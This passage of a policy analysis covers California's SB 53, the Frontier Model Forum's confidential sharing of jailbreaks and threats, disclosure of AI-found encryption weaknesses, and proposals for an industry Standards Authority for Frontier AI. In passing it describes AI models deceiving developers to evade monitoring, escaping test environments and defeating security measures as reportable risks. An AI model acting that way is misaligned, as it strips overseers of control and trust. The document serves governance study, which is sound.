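| Consequence | If a check fails, the run can't start. If a model makes an unapproved connection, the member stops all tests in that type of environment until the outside team confirms the repair. If the member lacks evidence for any run in the sample, or restarts tests without that confirmation, the body suspends its certificate and publishes the reason. |

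## What AI developers must disclose and report: California's SB 53 and the Frontier Model Forum

Rules on test environments would leave each developer with a lot of evidence, and someone has to decide who may see it. AI developers already have two arrangements for sharing safety information. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires them to publish some of it and send some to the state. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, lets rival developers warn each other privately. Both leave gaps that a self-regulatory body would have to fill.

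### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Many of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An independent start-up with a very capable model but few customers would therefore be exempt from much of the law.

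| Subject | All frontier developers | Extra duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as release date and intended uses | Results of catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | None |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state regular summaries |
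| Maximum fine | None specified | $1 million per violation |

The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. SB 53 doesn't prescribe an answer for any of them. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young audit industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement.

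Still, a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. That is an improvement on the voluntary pledges that Rost rated, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to take "appropriate precautions" is almost impossible to break. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A self-regulatory body could help by setting minimum contents for every member's framework.

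The fines are small. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer in the earlier example, which saves $50 million by skipping security work, even if the state were certain to find out. Only California's attorney general can bring a case.

Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 doesn't assign any official to check these redactions. Inspectors from an AI body could do so by reading a sample of the originals on the developer's premises.

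### Which incidents the state hears about

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

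Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

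The deadline is 15 days from discovery. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Under these definitions, a developer wouldn't have to report that spies had copied a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. The break-ins during the 2026 cybersecurity tests didn't injure anyone either, so they would probably count only under the fourth heading, and even that is debatable. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one.

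An AI self-regulatory body should therefore ask for reports of near misses too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues against defining too broadly what companies must report, because trivial reports could bury serious ones, and it favors voluntary channels for near misses. That worry is reasonable for an agency that oversees hundreds of companies, but a body with a handful of members could read every report they sent.

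Fifteen days is also long compared with the 72 hours certificate authorities get for a first report. The Forum wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, since a company that has to explain a failure too early may get the cause wrong. But SB 53 requires only a short statement of what happened, which the developer can amend later, so California could shorten the deadline without forcing developers to guess the cause.

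A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It doesn't have to announce that it has begun training a model. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that earlier notice would help governments prepare. The main benefit for an AI body would be time to arrange inspections before the model existed.

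SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have good reason to report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

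At Peach Bottom, the engineers who went to the regulator were on loan from General Electric. SB 53's new whistleblower protection would not cover contractors like them, and it doesn't mention reports to a private self-regulatory body. Members of such a body for AI could use their own contracts to extend the protection to contractors and to reports made to the body.

### The first year, and what California wants next

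The public can't yet see how many incidents developers have reported. The state's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised, combined figures. The public learned about the break-ins of 2026 from the companies' own announcements.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53, in November 2026. The study describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and public bodies then check the companies' claims. The law aims to produce evidence for later policy, since nobody knew enough in 2025 to write detailed rules. A year after the law passed, the study still treated some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover,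 how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

They also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, though these criticisms don't obviously make either employer look better.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, according to Ziosi et al. New York's RAISE Act is stricter in places. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

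California is already planning to go further. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's rules in September 2026, just after signing a law on certifying outside organisations to check models. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures.

The recommendations the review produced on 18 November would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and release, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Developers would have to report more incidents. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor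 without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts these requirements with the voluntary approach in Washington.

A shutdown power would give AI something like the regulator that backed INPO, but none of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, and legislators have introduced bills on independent oversight and self-improvement, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it, an AI self-regulatory body that relied on California as its backstop could suddenly lose that backstop.

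### How the Frontier Model Forum shares warnings

Under SB 53, developers report information to the state, which has no duty to warn other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023, fills part of that gap. Its director told a congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

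All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal model weights. It also covers "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a member might warn the others that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

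Members exchange this information in confidence and may use it only for nine safety and security purposes listed by the Forum. A company could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to strengthen its own safeguards, for instance, but not in a sales pitch. Members may also use the information to create training data that closes known safety gaps. That would be hard to police, because the same data might also make a model more useful to customers.

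Competition law limits what the members can discuss. Rivals who exchange information can break the law even if they never agree on a price, because knowing each other's plans makes it easier to stop competing. The Forum therefore keeps the scope narrow and runs the exchange through legal and technical systems designed for antitrust compliance. Sharing a jailbreak is fairly safe, but sharing a capability of concern is riskier, since a warning about an unreleased model also reveals something about a future product. If members responded to the warning by agreeing to hold their models back, they would be restricting supply together, which is a much more serious antitrust risk. Congress could reduce the uncertainty with an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

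The Forum also wants to keep sharing apart from compulsory reporting, much as NERC separates E-ISAC from its enforcement staff.

### What outsiders can learn about the Forum

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the exchange had helped the Forum develop guidance on prompts that could serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes. It gave no numbers and no examples of one company fixing a flaw because another had warned it.

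The full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear whether or how the Forum enforces it (*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*). A member that kept quiet about a serious flaw might not be breaking any rule.

In the most specific account of the exchange in use, *The Zero-Day Monster* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese developers copying their models. Developers copy a model by training a new one on its answers. The article calls this the Forum's first operational use, which seems inconsistent with the Forum's announcement two months earlier. This use of the Forum fits the pattern in the chemical industry, where members did better at preventing accidents, which hurt them too, than at reducing pollution. Copying costs AI developers money, so they have a strong reason to cooperate against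 it whether or not it endangers anyone else.

| | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory above the thresholds | Voluntary |
| Who hears about a problem | State officials | Other members |
| Which problems | Mostly ones that have already hurt someone | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | None announced |
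| What the public sees | Frameworks, reports on models and yearly totals | General updates |
| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million for a large developer | None announced |

The Forum could publish more without helping attackers, such as the number of warnings of each kind, the typical time between a discovery and a warning, and the share of members that acted on each warning. An AI body that took over the exchange could also make warnings compulsory, which would stop members from benefiting from their rivals' warnings while withholding their own discoveries.

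The Forum plans to invite other frontier developers to share information. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that a group led by Nvidia has proposed a competing Shared AI Findings Exchange. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Having several channels is better than having none, but companies need to know which one to contact first when time is short.

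### When a model finds a weakness in encryption

The hardest information to handle is a discovery that is dangerous before it has caused any harm. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" encryption standards based on different mathematics to replace the vulnerable ones. Most organisations haven't finished switching.

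In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in some existing cryptography. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, as the companies explained in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

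The public got the news in pieces. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reconstruct the week:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which outside experts consider impractical |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) calls for faster upgrades and cites private disclosures from AI companies |
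| 2 December | Eight technology companies back the call, while US agencies say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the separate weaknesses in existing encryption |

Rumours spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. An American official felt the need to tell people they didn't have to hoard food.

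Keeping the attack method secret is easy to defend. A software company can often fix a bug in days, but replacing an encryption standard means changing an enormous number of devices and programs. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more money and expertise than most, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to a new standard until the first half of 2027. Publishing the attack now would give criminals and spies months or years to use it. A rough outline might be enough, because another AI model could fill in the missing steps.

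Keeping the existence of a weakness secret is much harder to defend. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a working attack, so an organisation with long-lived secrets needs to start switching encryption early. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others soon could too. The joint statement endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked the companies to pause such research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

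Openness also lets other people check the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about earlier discoveries, explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to check and often requires human experts, even with a computer-checked proof. A developer with a complete attack could prove it without revealing the method by returning the secret half of a test key that outsiders had created. To prove a subtler weakness, it would have to show the mathematics to someone it trusted.

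A self-regulatory body could agree on a timetable before anyone discovers the next weakness. In the version below, the deadlines are counted from when the developer's own experts confirm the weakness. These deadlines are only a starting point.

| When | Who | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | Cleared officials at two government agencies | Everything they need to repeat the attack |
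| Within 72 hours | The self-regulatory body | The affected algorithm, who has access to the details, and a digital fingerprint of the full report |
| Within a week | A few independent cryptographers | The method, which they study on the developer's computers |
| Within two weeks | Named security staff at other developers | The affected algorithm and the kinds of request their models should refuse |
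| Within 30 days, or immediately after a leak | The public | That the weakness exists, how urgent it is, and what to replace first |
| Once most important systems have switched | The public | The method, and the dates of the discovery and of each report |

The government should be told first because it can protect its own secrets and coordinate the repair. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer that a weakness go unfixed. The second agency told should therefore be a civilian one, such as NIST. Other countries rely on the same encryption, so their officials should also be told before the public.

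The body needs the fingerprint but not the method. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported their findings promptly, but outsiders can't check this without the dates. With a fingerprint on file, the body could later confirm when the developer reported the weakness.

Other developers need a warning because a customer might get one of their models to find the same attack. This warning is the riskiest disclosure in the table, because a rival that learned which algorithm was weak could point its best model at it and might find the attack within days. The developer should therefore warn only named staff, and only after making its first reports to government. To stay within competition law, it should share information about the danger and the defence but not its plans for releasing the model.

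The public announcement needn't always name the algorithm. In December the advice to almost everyone was to move to the post-quantum standards, so naming the algorithm would have helped attackers more than defenders. But if only one common product were at risk, its users would have to know which one. The government, the developer and the makers of the affected software should write a single announcement in advance in case of a leak. That might have prevented much of the confusion in December.

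Some discoveries don't need tiers. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. But if an attack were practical and no replacement existed, 30 days would be too soon.

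SB 53 wouldn't enforce any of this timetable. A discovery that hasn't hurt anyone normally isn't a critical safety incident, although it might appear in a developer's confidential summary of risks from internal use. The discovery would fit the Forum's definition of a capability of concern, but sharing it would be voluntary. An AI body could make the timetable a condition of membership, but it couldn't bind the government, which might ask a developer to stay silent for longer. The developer should then have to tell the body who asked, why and until when, and the body should publish the request once the secrecy ends.

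## The AI companies' plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Many questions about it remain open, including whether members would have to report dangerous discoveries, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. But SAFA grew out of two published proposals, both of which would have put the body under federal supervision.

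### Google's version

Google's June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would fund it, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, in proportions that Google left open. A federal agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it and hold a veto. Google cited existing bodies as models, including FINRA, NERC and the American Medical Association. The last is an odd choice because American doctors can practise without joining it.

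Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google would start with SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and soon replace it with a capability test. The test would cover models that could meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It doesn't include loss of control, though a model that could hack its way out of a test environment would probably qualify anyway.

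Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and tested the model properly. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had kept to the framework. The auditor would work from a standard set of documents, such as model cards, the summaries of a model's abilities and test results that developers usually publish anyway. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would go only to FARO.

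An auditor who sees only standard documents can't pick test runs at random or notice which records are missing. Google argues that auditors should start with procedures and move on to results later, because nobody has yet agreed on good benchmarks. That is a fair reason to start with procedures, but it doesn't justify keeping everything from the public. Certificate authorities have to publish their audit reports, and a developer could publish a summary without revealing any weaknesses.

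Google also wanted common rules on incident reports but suggested no deadline. It said FARO's rules would bind its members but named no penalty for breaking them.

### Hassabis's test before release

A month later, Hassabis proposed a more ambitious body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would help test the models, alongside federal agencies and the national laboratories, instead of relying on developers' own claims. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

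Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The lack of a minimum period is a weakness in the first stage. A developer could comply by handing over its model the day before launch, which would leave the authority too little time to find problems.

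Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on the body's benchmarks. These scores measure danger better than computing power does, but nobody would know whether the rules apply to a model until someone had run the benchmarks, and a developer would benefit from a low score. The body could use computing power, which is known before training starts, to decide which models to test, and then use the test results to decide which need the strictest safeguards.

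Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis was much vaguer about the other duties, saying developers would be "encouraged" to publish model cards, vet key staff and maintain strong cybersecurity. They would also work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release, but he didn't mention a general duty to report incidents.

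### How the government dropped out

On 17 July, three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled because it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, a summary of The Information's reporting.

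李's longer Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia as the cause. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. If so, even the companies may not know whether SAFA is a first step towards federal supervision or a way to delay it.

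The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is the firmest evidence that the project exists. The information about its name, its planned functions and the decision to go ahead without the government comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information later that month.

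The White House and leading AI companies also agreed a voluntary accord in September. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a self-regulation standard. By early December, the three companies had not announced that SAFA had opened.

### What SAFA would do

In the table below, the columns for FARO and Hassabis's body come from the published proposals. Everything in the SAFA column is either reported from unnamed sources or still unknown.

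| | FARO (June) | Hassabis's body (July) | SAFA (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Supervision and a veto | Supervision | Reportedly none |
| Money | Industry | Mostly industry | Unknown |
| Board | Independent directors and industry | Includes technical experts and open-source representatives | Leaders under discussion |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations at first, then by ability | By benchmark scores | SAFA would set the threshold |
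| Testing | Developer attests that it tested properly | Body and federal agencies test before release | Outside testers, and perhaps SAFA itself |
| Security | Developer's framework must cover it | Encouraged | Common standards, contents unknown |
| Incident reports | Common rules, no deadline | Only cooperation on critical flaws | Common rules, contents unknown |
| Publication | Safety frameworks, but not audits | Model cards, encouraged | Unknown |
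| Auditors | Outside firms, once a year | Outside auditors help with tests | Outside auditors that SAFA certifies |
| If a company refuses | No penalty named | Nothing at first, later no access to the US market | Undecided or unannounced |

The last row is the most worrying. Hassabis's plan would eventually have let the body shut a model out of the American market, a penalty as heavy as expulsion from FINRA, but only a government can do that. Without government backing, SAFA would need a gatekeeper such as a cloud provider or a large customer, and none of the reports mentions one.

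The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models, but some members of the group reportedly doubt that it has the resources to keep up. They would supplement CAISI's tests with others. Duplication could be useful, since a model that passed one set of tests might fail another.

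SAFA would also work out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made, which could be one of its more valuable jobs. Volunteers caught Entrust repeating old commitments because its earlier promises were on a public website. SAFA could keep a similar public record of every promise its members make, with the date and reason for each change.

According to 李, possible leaders with political experience include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, President Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the research organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list. Well-known figures might help SAFA in Washington, but its independence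 will depend more on who can dismiss them. SAFA will also need rules on conflicts of interest. For example, an adviser on the board of a member's foundation should have to leave that board or stay out of decisions about that member.

### Who should write the standards?

Nguyen and colleagues published their criticism when everyone still expected a federal role. Nguyen used to be chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They raise five design questions:

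- Can the body be independent of the companies that fund it?
- How will it handle findings that are themselves national security secrets?
- Why should the public and other countries accept its judgements?
- Will it have guaranteed access to models, and enough skilled staff?
- Can anyone yet measure safety well enough to certify it?

To protect the body's independence, they would divide its work between organisations with separate budgets. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would receive no industry money. Industry would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Institutions with a public mission would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, which can do classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

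They compare an evaluator that depends on developers' money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Separate budgets matter more for SAFA than for FINRA, because SAFA's members could stop paying and still stay in business.

It would be hard to find someone other than the AI companies to pay. Even funding from charities led critics to question IMPRESS's independence. But the standard-writers wouldn't need much computing power. Fifty specialists, at Thomas's estimate of $1 million each, would cost $50 million a year, which a government or several foundations could afford.

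SAFA could easily adopt Nguyen and colleagues' proposal on access. Evaluators currently get access to a model when its developer allows it, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and access in the same contract, including access to models that developers use only internally. A developer then couldn't quietly withdraw either the funding or the access while continuing to provide the other.

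They would have evaluators certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, because models change quickly. They would also have SAFA be honest that its early results were provisional. But Responsible Care's auditors certified processes too, and later studies found no clear benefit, so SAFA should also publish its test results and state how uncertain they are.

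Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks separate budgets wouldn't be enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* gives six minimum requirements for a federal law. Developers may advise on standards, but government must have the final authority to set and enforce them. Models must pass a substantive evaluation before release, independent examiners must check developers' practices, and the law must include a clear procedure for stopping a dangerous release. Finally, a federal law that doesn't meet these conditions must not override state laws. ARI says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

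ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) turns these principles into a detailed plan. It separates whether a developer follows its own framework from whether that framework is good enough, two questions that FARO's early audits would blur. Private examiners could eventually help check compliance, but government would always judge the framework itself. A developer with a weak framework could pass FARO's audit every year but would fail under ARI's plan.

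The government would also review the minimum standards regularly and could never let the public's margin of safety fall. If one developer showed that a stronger precaution worked, the regulator could require every developer to adopt it. A developer that had already paid for the precaution might welcome this, because its rivals would then have to pay for it too.

SAFA's supporters can reasonably reply that ARI's plan needs Congress, where AI legislation has largely stalled. The Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one academic interviewed for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Another thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate. A private body could start work within months and give legislators tested rules to copy.

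The companies also have plans for legislation, some of which would limit what states can do. OpenAI's June blueprint would write recent state laws into federal law, strengthen CAISI and then stop states from making their own rules, according to a review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). ARI, by contrast, would let states go further than the federal minimum. If SAFA seemed to have the problem under control, Congress might find it easier to override laws like SB 53.

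### Who should be able to stop a release?

Amodei's company is helping to found SAFA, yet he wants a much stronger regulator. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to airliners and would base their regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Government-approved testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the model's release. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) identified this power as his main disagreement with Hassabis. Amodei wanted a federal agency to have it from the start, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests.

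Amodei (2026) set out a broader version of the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. It would also let the government stop developers from training a dangerous model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He also called for a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Stanton reports that he warned that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

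This is an unusually direct admission from a founder, and it gives critics an obvious question to ask SAFA. It isn't quite a contradiction, because a company can support a weak arrangement now and a strong one later.

The best argument against Amodei's regulator is that a government might abuse it. An official who can block a model can delay one company's product to help a rival, or demand political favours in return for approval. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

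Events in 2026 make this worry more concrete, but they don't necessarily support leaving government out. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and had not specified its criteria. SAFA wouldn't take away the government's power to do this, but a law could at least set out who may use that power and on what grounds.

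Under ARI's proposal, only senior officials in named offices could issue an emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Amodei also wants a defined procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. These safeguards would not stop every abuse, but a company could challenge a court application much more easily than a private phone call from the White House.

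### Private regulators that compete

In another group of designs, government would oversee private bodies that do most of the regulating. Under Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, every developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed private body. Amodei accepts a version of this as an alternative to a government testing agency.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has proposed a voluntary version. The government would authorise several private bodies, which could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer that chose one and met its heightened standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over what users did with its models. If a criminal used a certified model to plan a fraud, for example, the victim normally couldn't win damages from the developer.

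Competition among several bodies could help because nobody knows the best way to test a model. One body might rely on hacking exercises and another on inspectors inside the company, and the government could compare their records. The government could also close a bad body and leave the others running, whereas losing SAFA would leave nothing in its place.

As with the children's privacy programmes, though, companies could shop for the most lenient regulator. Private bodies would be more tempted to be lenient in AI, because there are so few developers. A body with four members might lose a quarter of its income if one left. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and ARI suggests more that could be added. Developers' fees could go through a government-run fund, and a cap could limit the share of an examiner's revenue that comes from any one developer. In ARI's final phase, each developer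 would choose one examiner and the government would assign another, so that a large gap between their findings would reveal that one was lenient.

Protection from lawsuits is a good incentive only if lawsuits are a real threat. Suppose a developer expects claims over misuse to cost it $40 million a year. It would join a body whose rules cost $30 million a year to follow. If courts seldom held developers responsible and the expected cost was $10 million, it would stay out.

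The protection also removes a reason to take precautions that the private body hasn't thought of. If a developer must compensate strangers for harm, spending $5 million on a safeguard that prevents $20 million of harm saves it money, but with immunity it would spend the $5 million and save nothing. ARI therefore refuses to let any examination result protect a developer from being sued.

Supporters of Ball's plan can reply that lawsuits are a poor way to control catastrophic risk, because courts act years after the harm and a developer that caused a large enough disaster couldn't pay the damages. That supports having rules as well as liability, but it doesn't show why a developer that follows the rules needs immunity. It might work better if compliance protected a developer only from punitive damages, as recognition does for newspapers that belong to IMPRESS, and victims could still recover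 their losses.

### When does cooperation become a cartel?

The Straits Times reports that the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has already accused the dominant American developers of using safety as cover for a "cartel". American competition law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition, and a company harmed by one can sue for three times its losses. The legal risk to SAFA depends on what its members agree to do.

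Writing standards is the least risky activity under competition law, provided that rivals get a fair hearing. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential fire safety code and vote against allowing plastic pipes. The Supreme Court later held that the steel pipe makers could be liable. Closed developers would risk a similar case if they filled SAFA's committees and wrote a standard that no open model could meet.

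A 2004 law gives some protection to organisations that write voluntary standards. If they notify the government, someone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses, not triple damages. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals, so SAFA would have a legal as well as a political reason to admit Cohere and open-source developers to its committees.

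Excluding a company is riskier. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why or letting him respond. If SAFA asked cloud providers to stop serving a developer, it would need at least the notice, hearing and written reasons that section 15A requires of FINRA. Even those might not be enough unless a regulator could review the decision. It would be safer for SAFA to publish its findings and let each cloud provider or customer decide for itself, as browser makers do.

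An agreement to slow down together would carry the greatest legal risk, because limiting how fast competitors improve their products is close to what competition law exists to prevent. Hassabis suggested that the body he proposed could coordinate such an agreement, and Amodei (2026) argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. In 1978 American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

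Encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect SAFA's founders from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. SAFA's founders would need a law exempting them, or supervision by an agency that Congress had authorized to provide it. If Congress had created FARO, it might have had such supervision.

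A slowdown may also favour whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei made his proposal, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The objection would apply even if Amodei were completely sincere, because a rule that freezes everyone's position benefits the leader.

A company can still slow down on its own. According to Stanton, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Decisions like these carry little legal risk, but competitors don't have to do the same, which is why Amodei wants a law.

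### Developers that stay outside

Meta and many developers of open models aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments, according to 李, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The report doesn't explain how SAFA could apply its standards to a company that hasn't joined.

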